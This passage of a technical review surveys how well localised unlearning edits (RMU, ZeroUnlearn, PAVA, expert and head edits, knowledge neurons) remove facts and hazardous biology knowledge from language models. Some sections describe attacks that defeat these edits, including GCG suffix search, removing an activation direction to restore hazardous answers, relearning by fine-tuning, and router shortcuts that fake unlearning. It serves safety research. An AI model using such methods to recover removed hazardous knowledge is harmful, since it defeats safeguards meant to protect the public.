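They also ran a relearning test on these athletes, retraining each edited model on the true sports of half the forget set and testing it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to as much as 63% after edits based on causal tracing, but only to about 20% after lookup edits. Guessing among three sports would score about 33%, so 20% is no evidence that the knowledge returned. But the paper's appendix describes the whole-model, all-MLP and random edits as "competitive" on this test, so the advantage of lookup edits is mainly over tracing. The other tasks couldn't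 show whether lookup edits resist relearning better. Models that had unlearned an entire sport all recovered fully, which is unsurprising because half the basketball players are enough to suggest the answer for the rest. On CounterFact, no more than 7% returned after any method.

Probe results were similar. Probes could still recover the original sport from early layers almost perfectly after edits based on tracing, and their accuracy was lowest after lookup edits. This evidence is less independent than the multiple-choice result, because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the lookup layers.

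One test of whether other methods target extraction used masks trained to unlearn facts by setting about 6 million weights to zero. When the mask could remove weights anywhere in the model, it removed 1.3% of those in extraction heads and 0.10% of those in lookup MLPs. When causal tracing was used to choose where to edit, the shares were 0.11% and 0.13%. The idea that other methods target extraction therefore fits unrestricted training much better than it fits causal tracing.

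### When random neurons do as well

Localisation is also supposed to limit side effects, since training fewer weights should leave more of the model unchanged. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They tried to remove 10% of TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictitious authors. The units they selected for training were the output vectors of individual MLP neurons.

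Comparing unlearning methods is awkward because one may forget more and another retain more. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by mixing the weights of the original model, $\theta_o$, with those of the unlearned model, $\theta_u$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta_u$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives a series of models that have forgotten more and more. Each series was scored in two ways.

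**AUES** (area under the exact strength curve) is based on how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest word for word. If the model needs the first $k$ of an answer's $|y|$ tokens, its exact strength is $1 - k/|y|$, so needing 5 tokens of a 20-token answer gives a score of 0.75. Forgetting is one minus the average exact strength on the forget set, and retention is the average exact strength on the retain set. AUES is the area under the curve of retention plotted against forgetting for every mixture. A larger area means the model retains more for the same amount of forgetting.

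**MU95** is TOFU's forgetting score at the point in the series where the model's general usefulness on TOFU has fallen to 95% of its original level. The score compares the model's answers with those of a model that never saw the forget set. The values are negative, and higher is better.

Lee and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing the top 10% of output vectors. The first ranks vectors by how strongly they activate on the forget set. MemFlex selects those with large gradients on the forget set that point in a different direction from their gradients on the retain set. WAGLE scores each vector by its contribution to forgetting against its effect on retention. A random 10% did better than all three on both measures and in both models. On Llama, for example, the random vectors had an AUES of 0.529, compared with 0.491 to 0.525 for those the three methods selected. The comparison may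 be a little unfair to MemFlex and WAGLE, because neither was designed to select whole output vectors and Lee and colleagues had to adapt them.

Inaccurate localization could explain that result, so Lee and colleagues next ran an experiment in which they knew exactly where the knowledge was. They trained a model on the retain set alone, then taught it the forget set while updating only a random 10% of the output vectors. They then unlearned the forget set by editing either those vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, editing the right vectors made no significant difference to AUES or MU95, with every p-value above 0.3. With five random seeds per comparison, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the differences didn't consistently favour the right vectors either.

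Changing the wrong vectors can still give the desired output, because an MLP layer adds its vectors' contributions together. In the earlier invented example, LeBron James's name gave activations of 2 and 1 to neurons with the output vectors $v_1 = 0.8b + 0.6c$ and $v_2 = 0.5b + 0.9d$, where $b$ stands for basketball. An editor can remove basketball from the layer's output without touching $v_1$, by changing $v_2$ to $-1.6b + 0.9d$. The basketball terms then cancel, since $2 \times 0.8 - 1.6 = 0$. Lee and colleagues saw something like this on a large scale when they trained vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set. Training the wrong vectors came about as close to those outputs as training the right ones.

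But in the invented example, $v_1$ still contains basketball, so any later training that weakens the second neuron would bring it back. Lee and colleagues' results show that editing the wrong vectors can hide knowledge as well as editing the right ones. They did not run a relearning test, so their results don't show whether editing the wrong vectors can remove knowledge as durably.

### Why a map can go out of date

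An editor locates the knowledge before training begins, but training changes the model. Chen and colleagues studied these changes in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B by tracking circuits, the small sets of weight matrices and connections that account for a model's behaviour on a task. At each stage of fine-tuning, they measured how much the importance of every connection had changed. Circuits changed even on tasks the model already answered perfectly, and attention components changed more than MLPs.

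This is a problem for any method that trains only the components on the map. A component that is unimportant before training may become important during it, and freezing the component prevents that. On arithmetic, training 800 components from the map worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP. The benefit seems to have come from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

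Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model, mapped the result, then went back to the original model and trained only the components on the new map. This gave higher accuracy on arithmetic, which supports their explanation, but it doesn't save work because the editor has to do the full training first. They suggest that gradient-based maps, such as those from attribution patching, may predict the changes better. On arithmetic, however, the attribution-patching map gave 73% accuracy, compared with 74% for the method in their main experiments.

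Knowledge may be a special case because it depends more on MLPs, whose circuits move less. On two sets of factual questions, Chen and colleagues' circuits included 41% and 56% of the model's MLP components. The figure was 6% for induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, as when a model has seen "Vernon Dursley" and completes "Petunia Durs" with "ley". They compared unlearning this skill with unlearning hazardous biology from the WMDP-Bio data set:

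| Task | Components trained | Forgetting | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | Mapped | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| | Whole model | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Induction | Mapped | 95.5% | 36.7% |
| | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| | Whole model | 87.3% | 32.4% |

The map helped more with biology than with induction, as predicted, but components chosen with it beat random ones by only two percentage points on forgetting (100% minus accuracy on the target task). Results about facts may also not carry over to other things an editor might want to remove. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most editing research studies facts because facts offer a clear target and established measures.

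### How far the results conflict

The missing relearning test makes it hard to compare Lee and colleagues' findings with Guo and colleagues'. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) help fill this gap. They also knew where the knowledge was in their models, because they had trained invented people's personal details into chosen weights. They found that existing unlearning methods performed well on outputs but mostly missed those weights, and that attacks could bring the details back. A simple gradient-based method limited to those weights erased the details and resisted the attacks.

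| Study | What the editor selects | Main measure of success | Tries to bring knowledge back? | Does the location matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | One or five MLP layers | Probability of the target answer | No | Tracing adds almost nothing |
| Guo and colleagues | Groups of MLP layers | Other question formats, relearning | Yes | Yes, compared with tracing |
| Lee and colleagues | 10% of MLP output vectors | Forgetting against retention | No | No |
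| Chen and colleagues | Weight matrices | Accuracy on target and other tasks | No | Slightly, for knowledge |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Individual weights | Outputs, attacks that recover knowledge | Yes | Yes |

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from how they measure success. Edits to many parts of a model can change its outputs, so location matters little when success depends only on outputs. Location seems to matter more when someone tries to recover the knowledge. The training also differed. Guo and colleagues used retain data to protect other facts, while Lee and colleagues deliberately left it out because an editor might not have it. That difference could change how much damage an edit in the wrong place does.

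The evidence that it matters where a model is edited is still weak. In Guo and colleagues' relearning test, editing random components worked nearly as well as editing the lookup layers, which is closer to what Lee and colleagues would predict. Boglioni and colleagues put the details to forget and the details to keep in separate sets of weights, so an edit in the right place could avoid changing the other people's details. Ordinary training doesn't separate them this way. In their experiment, Lee and colleagues had already trained every weight on the retain set, including the vectors they later trained on the forget set.

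No one can directly check a map of where knowledge sits in an ordinary model. Boglioni and colleagues point out that comparing two localisation methods only shows whether they agree. An editor can still check whether a map is useful by editing one copy of the model where the map indicates, making the same edit to a random set of components of the same kind and size in another copy, and putting both through a relearning test. If both copies do equally well, the map didn't improve the edit.

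## Editing whole layers and attention heads

Layers and attention heads are part of a model's architecture, so an editor can pick one without training a second model to find it. But each layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers has roughly 200 million weights, and the model runs every layer whenever it recalls a fact. Choosing a layer therefore does little to separate the target knowledge from the rest of what the model knows, and the editor has to rely on the training data and the loss to do that.

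### How RMU scrambles a layer

RMU is the standard method for editing at the level of layers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a way to remove hazardous knowledge, alongside thousands of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, computer security and chemistry. The first version, CUT, compared the model's activations on "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and trained the model to shift its activations on hazardous text from expert towards novice. RMU uses a random direction instead.

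RMU keeps one copy of the model frozen and trains another. Before training, the editor chooses a layer and draws a random vector $u$ of length one, which then stays fixed. Let $h(x)$ be the trained copy's activation at that layer on text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ the frozen copy's. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f} \lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r} \lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

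where $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set. The forget loss, on the left, pulls the activations on all hazardous text towards the same point, $c\,u$. The retain loss, on the right, penalises any change on other text, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily.

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to layer 7 of the model Zephyr-7B, with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}200$. They trained layers 5, 6 and 7 for 500 steps and left the other 29 layers unchanged. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 28.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training so few layers also saves memory, which let Li and colleagues use CUT on a 34-billion-parameter model.

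The random vector, which is unrelated to biology, works because the later layers receive almost the same input whether the question is about anthrax or influenza. That input contains too little information to produce the right answer. Huu-Tien and colleagues predicted that this would make the model less confident, and found that the edited model's highest word scores were lower than the original's on the WMDP questions. An RMU model tends to give wrong or nonsensical answers instead of refusing.

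The same mechanism explains why RMU resists a well-known attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG adds a string of characters to a prompt and uses gradients to decide which characters to swap until the model gives a forbidden answer. Li and colleagues tried it on one biology prompt and one security prompt. The original 34-billion-parameter model gave forbidden answers in under 50 steps, but the CUT-edited model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Huu-Tien and colleagues explain that once every hazardous prompt leads to the same activation, swapping characters has almost no effect, so the gradients are close to zero.

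That explanation makes the result less reassuring, because a search with no useful gradient will fail whether or not the knowledge is still in the weights. RMU left 29 of Zephyr's 32 layers unchanged. Attacks that act directly on the activations do better. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports a substantial rise in biology accuracy after removing a single direction from an RMU model's activations. Another post on the forum LessWrong is titled *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*.

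### What a layer edit damages

RMU suits subjects too broad to list fact by fact. Li and colleagues used research papers as the biology forget set and did not train on the test questions, so the method had to generalise from the papers to the whole subject, at the risk of also affecting knowledge outside it.

CUT reduced Zephyr's average score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Accuracy stayed about the same on college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply on virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the targets. Large drops in a few subjects barely change an average over dozens, so an editor needs to test the subjects closest to the targets separately.

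The retain set is a likely cause, because Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles, and training on these does little to preserve introductory virology. They had also collected harmless biology and security texts, but found that CUT worked better without them, because training on text too similar to the forget set restored some of the knowledge that had just been removed. The editor therefore has to choose between protecting nearby knowledge and removing the target thoroughly.

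*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) faults RMU itself for pushing activations without regard to which features are affected. Researchers still use RMU as a baseline, as in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), but newer methods, such as the one in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), achieve lower accuracy on hazardous questions and slightly higher accuracy on general ones than RMU does.

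### Which layer to edit

Huu-Tien and colleagues applied RMU to different layers of Zephyr-7B with a target activation length of $c = 6.5$. It worked at any layer from 3 to 10 and worked poorly from layer 11 onwards. The difference came from the length of the activations, so it isn't evidence that the hazardous knowledge sits in the early layers. In those layers, activations on hazardous text were shorter than 6.5, and training lengthened them to the target. In the later layers they were already longer than 6.5, so training barely changed their length and the forget loss never converged.

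Adaptive RMU, a variant of RMU, sets the target's length to five times the activation's original length. Across layers 11 to 31, it lowered biology accuracy by 15.6 points more than RMU did. So RMU failed in later layers mostly because of a poor choice of $c$, and its failure there is weak evidence of where the knowledge is.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the opposite problem in *ZeroUnlearn*, where they couldn't use early layers. They remove individual facts by rewriting the output vectors in three MLP layers. For each fact, they try to make the layer's new output perpendicular to the old one and close to a neutral target, such as the output associated with the end of a text, while keeping the layer's outputs the same on 100,000 samples of general text.

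To get the perpendicular output, ZeroUnlearn multiplies the matrix of output vectors, $W$, by a projection:

$$W_{\text{new}} = P\tilde{D}W, \qquad P = I - VV^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ span the layer's old outputs for the forgotten facts, and $\tilde{D}$ is chosen to meet the other two aims. Because $P$ acts last, the edited layer can't produce anything in those directions for any prompt, including prompts about other subjects. This does little harm when few facts are removed, since removing 50 takes away at most 50 of the layer's few thousand output dimensions, but the harm grows with the number of facts. On a version of CounterFact, accuracy on neighbouring facts was 20.6% after the removal of 10 facts, 14.9% after 50 and 12.2% after 1,000.

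Lin and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. In both of their Llama models, the effect at the last token of the subject's name peaked in the early layers, but editing those layers badly damaged the models' general abilities. They edited middle layers instead, including layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B and layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the effect at the last token of the whole prompt peaked. They give no figures for the damage, but it is plausible because an early layer's output affects every later layer. Huu-Tien and colleagues also found that adding the same noise disturbed early layers more than late ones.

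Editing later layers may limit what the edit can remove. By the middle of the model, earlier layers have already added many facts to the vector at the subject's name, and the edit doesn't change the weights that put them there. Lin and colleagues show that the edited layers' outputs differ greatly from the originals, but the method forces that to happen. They report no relearning test.

The method's results also depend heavily on the data, and claims of complete erasure apply to only one style of prompt. When a gradient-based version was used to remove 1,000 CounterFact facts from Llama-3.2-3B, the average probability of the original answers fell from 22.1% to zero on the original prompts, and from 19.6% to 5.1% on paraphrases. On zsRE, a set of ordinary questions and answers, it fell only from 33.8% to 25.3%.

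### Choosing layers by moving weights between models

Causal tracing shows which activations affect an answer, but a layer might only be passing on information that other weights supply. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) add a more direct test in *Where Identity Lives*. They studied multimodal models, which read images as well as text, and wanted to remove what a model had learned about particular people, such as where they live, without losing its ability to describe their photographs.

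In one study, researchers first traced the effects of replacing either a person's photograph or their name. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, names had their largest effect in MLP layers 0 to 5, and faces in layers 7 to 12, after the model had combined information from across the image. The researchers then copied weights into the base model from a version fine-tuned on the people's profiles, to see how much knowledge came with them. Copying the MLP weights alone produced 79% of the effect of copying both MLP and attention weights. The gain per layer was largest between layers 8 and 15.

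The last test estimated side effects. For each weight $\theta_j$, Ko and colleagues squared the gradient of the answer's score $S$ and averaged it over a set of questions:

$$F_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2\right]$$

A large $F_j$ means that small changes to the weight have a large effect on the answers. $F$ was calculated once for questions about identity ("Where does this person live?") and once for questions about appearance ("What color is this person's hair?"), and the two patterns were compared using cosine similarity. The overlap was lowest in the language model's MLP layers, which makes them the safest place to edit. It was higher in the language model's attention layers and highest in the parts that process images.

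Their method, PAVA, applies NPO only to the MLP layers with the largest tracing effects for faces. It needs no retain set, because it also trains the model to repeat its own earlier answers about the appearance of the people in the forget set. These are the shares of questions each model answered correctly afterwards:

| Method | Uses a retain set? | LLaVA: forgotten people | LLaVA: other people | Qwen2.5-VL: forgotten people | Qwen2.5-VL: other people |
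|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | | 72.0% | 71.1% | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| Gradient ascent | No | 36.0% | 51.8% | 40.0% | 61.2% |
| NPO | No | 54.0% | 61.2% | 60.0% | 73.5% |
| PAVA | No | 46.0% | 63.5% | 36.0% | 74.9% |
| Gradient ascent with retain data | Yes | 44.0% | 66.5% | 54.0% | 87.9% |

PAVA does better than NPO on every measure in the table, but the models still answer more than a third of the questions about forgotten people correctly. Some of the improvement comes from the questions about appearance, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right layers. Ko and colleagues say their ablations show that both help.

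The transplant result suggests one reason why knowledge remains after an edit limited to MLP layers. Attention weights alone restored 58% of the full effect, so they can supply much of the knowledge without the MLP weights. The test requires a copy of the model from before it learned the facts, which an editor usually doesn't have when removing something learned in pretraining.

### Experts that the router can avoid

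In a mixture-of-experts model, individual experts are smaller units to edit than whole layers. A router scores the experts for each token and runs only the highest-scoring ones. If a few experts handle most of the hazardous text, an editor could change only those. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) selects the experts that the forget set activates unusually often.

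Training can reduce the forget loss without changing the experts that hold the knowledge. Suppose a router runs the two highest-scoring experts, and on a question about anthrax the scores are 3.1 for expert A, 2.8 for B and 2.7 for C. If A holds the answer, training can lower A's score to 2.5. The router then picks B and C, and the model gets the question wrong even though A still holds the answer. *SEUF* (2024) calls this "fake unlearning". *GRIP* (2026) describes the same shortcut and limits how training can change the router.

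According to *SEUF*, freezing the router's weights isn't enough, because the router's scores also depend on the output of earlier layers, which training may have changed. The shortcut also causes damage, because once the router sends hazardous text to expert C, the forget loss starts to degrade C, which may have held nothing hazardous. *SEUF* attributes most of the loss in general ability to this damage. An editor can check for the change in routing by comparing which experts run on the forget set before and after the edit.

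These methods retrain experts, so they don't show what happens when one is deleted. Deletion would at least prevent the router from bypassing an expert that still stores the knowledge. But it would also remove everything else that expert does, and the router would send its tokens to other experts, which might store some of the same facts.

### Why silencing a head can leave the fact in place

At token $i$, an attention head adds

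$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \, W_O W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the (normalised) vector at token $j$, $A_{ij}$ is how much attention the head pays to that token, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies. Setting this sum to zero stops the head from passing anything on, but it doesn't change $x_j$.

In the basketball example, a head in layer 16 of Pythia 2.8B carries the athlete's sport from "James" to the end of the prompt. Silencing this head leaves the sport in the vector at "James", where a probe can find it and other heads can read it. The model might then fail to complete "LeBron James plays the sport of" but still pick basketball from a list. Silencing a relation head that promotes sports in general would also make the model worse at questions about other athletes, because that head contributes to the answer for every athlete.

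However, heads can store facts as well as move them. The learned matrix $W_O W_V$ can turn a representation of LeBron James into one of basketball even if the MLP layers never made that connection. Elhelo and Geva (2024) worked out what heads do from their weights alone, adding to Geva and colleagues' evidence of such mappings. The 58% that Ko and colleagues restored with attention weights is further evidence. For facts like these, deleting the head does remove stored knowledge, along with any other associations in the same matrix.

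Models can also compensate for a missing head, an effect researchers call self-repair. Later heads may contribute more when an earlier one is removed. Some of the compensation occurs because a transformer rescales the final vector to a standard length before calculating word scores, so removing one contribution gives the others more weight.

Suppose the final vector has a basketball component of 4, of which one head supplies 3, and a perpendicular component of 4 that is unrelated to sport. The vector's length is $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.66$, so rescaling it to a standard length of 1 makes the basketball component $4/5.66 \approx 0.71$. Silencing the head leaves components of 1 and 4 and a length of $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$, so the rescaled basketball component is $1/4.12 \approx 0.24$. Dividing by the original length instead would have given $1/5.66 \approx 0.18$.

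Self-repair makes a head's importance hard to judge. If silencing a head barely changes the answer, the head may have contributed little, or other parts of the model may have made up for its loss. An editor who silences heads one at a time could therefore miss heads that matter as a group. A failed edit is most likely to show up when the tester changes the question's format or trains the model a little further, because either change can lead the model to use other routes to the answer.

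### Using heads to guide another edit

Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, use heads to strengthen a layer edit. Their method, ALMPU, first finds the heads most involved in hazardous biology. It freezes the model and attaches a multiplier to each number in each head's output, then trains the multipliers to make the model better at predicting the forget set. A penalty keeps most multipliers near their starting values, and ALMPU selects the heads whose multipliers change most. In Zephyr-7B, many of these heads were in layers 5 to 9.

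ALMPU alternates between two kinds of training rather than deleting the selected heads. One is ordinary RMU. The other keeps the model's weights fixed and trains small vectors, which are added to the selected heads' outputs, to restore the original model's predictions on hazardous text. The aim is for RMU to find a change that such vectors can't undo.

Tian and Zhou then fine-tuned each unlearned model on samples of the forget set and measured its error rate on the biology questions. The original model's error rate was 35.4%, and guessing would give 75%. RMU started at 70.9%, fell to 51.6% after 10 samples and reached 36.1% after 50. ALMPU started at 70.1% and was still at 66.7% after 10 samples, but fell to 42.2% after 50. ALMPU therefore slowed the return of the knowledge but did not prevent it. When they fine-tuned on up to 500 samples of unrelated Wikipedia text instead, RMU and ALMPU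 both stayed above 68%.

They also tested whether it mattered which heads ALMPU used. All the heads in this comparison came from the layer that RMU targets:

| Error rate | Selected by ALMPU | Random 25% | Random 50% | Random 75% | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 70.1% | 69.2% | 67.8% | 64.3% | 63.9% |
| After 25 samples | 53.4% | 45.1% | 48.9% | 52.2% | 54.8% |
| After 50 samples | 42.2% | 38.2% | 40.1% | 40.3% | 43.1% |

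Using every head worked slightly better after fine-tuning than using only the selected ones. Before fine-tuning, selection improved the result by about six points. Randomly chosen sets of heads did worse after fine-tuning at every size, but Tian and Zhou don't say how many heads ALMPU selected, so it isn't clear which random set is the fair comparison.

An editor can also change part of what a head writes instead of silencing it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, do this to stop models from being distracted by irrelevant details in maths problems. From 20 pairs of problems, with and without a distracting detail, they calculate directions that represent the unwanted behaviour. If $d$ is one of these directions, with length one, and $W_O$ is a head's output matrix, the edit is

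$$W_O' = (I - dd^{\top})W_O$$

The head's output then has no component along $d$, but its components perpendicular to $d$ are unchanged. SWEET makes the same edit to the output vectors of MLP neurons.

To decide which units to edit, Fu and colleagues score each one by how much it writes along $d$, and they rank heads and neurons separately. In a single ranking, the 50 highest scores might all belong to heads and most of the next 450 to neurons. Editing the top 50 units would then change only heads, while editing the top 500 would change mostly neurons. If the larger edit worked better, it would be unclear whether the reason was the number of units or their kind.

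SWEET performed best when it edited every head with a positive score, so the ranking of those heads made no difference to the edit. For neurons, it edited the top 25%. Averaged over five models, accuracy on problems with distractions rose from 53.7% to 65.5%. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, accuracy rose from 66.4% to 72.6% when only heads were edited, 72.5% when only neurons were edited, and 75.7% when both were. The heads-only and neurons-only results aren't directly comparable, since SWEET used a different direction for each.

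Fu and colleagues used SWEET to change how a model reasons, not to remove facts. An editor could apply the same formula to a basketball direction, which would stop the chosen heads from writing "basketball" but let them carry other information. The vector at "James" would still contain his sport, as it does when an editor silences the whole head. Neither SWEET nor ALMPU tests whether editing heads alone can remove a fact, so they give little reason to make heads the main target for removal.

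## Editing individual neurons

A neuron is a much smaller target than a layer or an attention head. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, and silencing one removes a single term from the sum that forms its layer's output. If a handful of neurons stored a fact and did nothing else, silencing them would delete the fact without affecting the rest of the model. An influential early study made this look possible, but later work suggests that a fact usually depends on many neurons, which also have other uses.

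### Scoring knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. Given "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each MLP neuron by its contribution to the probability of "Dublin". Let $P(a)$ be that probability when the researcher sets the neuron's activation to $a$, and let $\bar{a}$ be the neuron's normal activation on this prompt. The score is

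$$\text{Attr} = \bar{a} \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{a}) \, d\alpha$$

This technique, called integrated gradients, raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value, here in 20 steps, and averages the gradient along the way. Averaging helps when the probability has already levelled off at the normal activation. The gradient there is close to zero, so attribution patching would underestimate the neuron's effect, but the average also includes the steeper gradients at lower activations.

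If the researcher changes only this neuron, the integral equals $P(\bar{a}) - P(0)$, which is how much silencing the neuron would lower the probability. The score therefore misses neurons that can compensate for one another, just as silencing heads one at a time misses heads that can do so.

A high-scoring neuron might only be responding to grammar or to one word in the prompt. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues put each fact into about nine phrasings and kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum in a set percentage of them. They started at 70% and adjusted the percentage until the facts in a relation had two to five neurons each on average. They ended up with 4.13 neurons per fact. Because they tuned the cutoff to give a number in that range, the result isn't evidence that BERT stores a fact in four neurons.

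Dai and colleagues found that setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing the most active neurons instead lowered the probability by only 1.5%, so the scores do pick out neurons that matter. But a 29% cut is far from removal, since an answer with a probability of 60% would fall to about 43% and would often still be the model's first choice.

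They also tried two lasting edits. To change a fact, they took the output vectors of its knowledge neurons, subtracted the old answer's word vector and added eight times the new one's. The new answer became BERT's top prediction for 34.4% of facts, compared with none when they edited random neurons. To erase a whole relation, such as place of birth, they zeroed the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between:

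| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The largest absolute increases are for birthplaces and occupations, where BERT's predictions were already very uncertain. The edit made its predictions only slightly less certain for citizenship, the relation it predicted best. The last column averages over all the other relations, so it could hide serious damage to a closely related one.

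Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, where BERT predicts the missing word, and most of the knowledge neurons they found were in the top layers. If BERT recalls facts the way GPT models do, these neurons belong to the extraction stage, and deleting them would leave the earlier representation of Ireland intact. Integrated gradients are still used, however. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a version of the method as its baseline for finding knowledge neurons.

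### Facts or word patterns

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They gave BERT sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses". The search found one neuron for the plural words and another for the singular ones, in the same top layers where it finds neurons for facts.

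Silencing the plural neuron also made BERT less likely to use plural words that had played no part in the search, such as "both" and "several". The probability of "scattered" fell too. That word tends to come before plural nouns but isn't itself plural, since "scattered rioting" is good English, which suggests that the neuron reflects more than grammatical number. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", which reflect how often words occur together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

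A model could store grammar and facts in the same way, so the grammar result doesn't by itself refute the idea of knowledge neurons. Whether a pattern of words counts as knowledge is partly a matter of definition. The more serious problem for someone editing a model is that the edits seldom changed its answer. In the sentences where silencing neurons had the most effect, BERT's accuracy fell only from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the data. If silencing the highest-scoring neurons doesn't change the answer, other parts of the model must be producing it.

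Edits to an MLP layer, like edits to neurons, can fail when a question is reworded. Niu and colleagues used ROME, which rewrites an MLP layer, to make GPT-2 XL say that a lawyer treats a toothache. When they asked about "tooth pain", the model still recommended a dentist.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Most interpretability research had moved on from neurons by then. Shone and Dunlap (2026) summarise the reasons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Single neurons were active on unrelated inputs. The representation of a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, which made neurons in different layers hard to compare. Facts also appeared to be spread over many neurons.

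The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models also seemed hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, Anthropic's researchers rated how interpretable its neurons were on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) still call polysemanticity a key barrier to interpreting language models.

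### Smaller circuits than expected

Some of the earlier pessimism about neurons arose because comparisons with sparse autoencoders had often used the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output vector, each of which is a sum over all the neurons in the layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. When they used the neurons' own activations $a_i$ instead, the circuits they found were about 100 times smaller.

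Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. The model reads an incomplete sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars", and $m$ is the difference between its scores for the right and wrong forms of the next verb. A circuit $C$ is a set of neurons, and two measures describe how well it accounts for the behaviour:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{only } C) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})} \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\text{all but } C) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}$$

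The neurons described in brackets keep their normal activations. Arora and colleagues set each of the others to its average activation over a data set, which is called mean ablation. Setting them to zero is simpler, but can give the later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive.

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness matters more for removal, because a value near 0 means silencing the circuit disables the behaviour about as thoroughly as silencing every neuron would. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect values on both measures. The grammar neurons in BERT may have had so little effect on its final choices because agreement between words takes a hundred neurons instead of one or two. However, the two results come from different models and different kinds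 of agreement.

Finding the right neurons also depended on the scoring method. Integrated gradients needed ten backward passes and selected somewhat larger circuits than RelP, which needs one. RelP calculates gradients using linear approximations of the model's nonlinear steps, but Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the unmodified model.

Almost every English sentence requires grammatical agreement, so results about agreement may not apply to facts. A second experiment came closer to testing facts, with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" On that question, 257 neurons had high scores. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state.

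They then took the most important neuron for naming a capital and varied its strength across 50 such questions. In most cases, changing this neuron alone switched the model's answer from the capital ("Austin") to the state ("Texas"). This would make a poor edit because the neuron plays the same role for other states, so using it to suppress Austin would suppress their capitals too. The model also still connects Dallas with Texas, and the test doesn't show that it has lost the connection between Texas and Austin.

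### How clean are neurons?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons in modern models can be understood on their own. He had earlier helped build the case for polysemanticity. He estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

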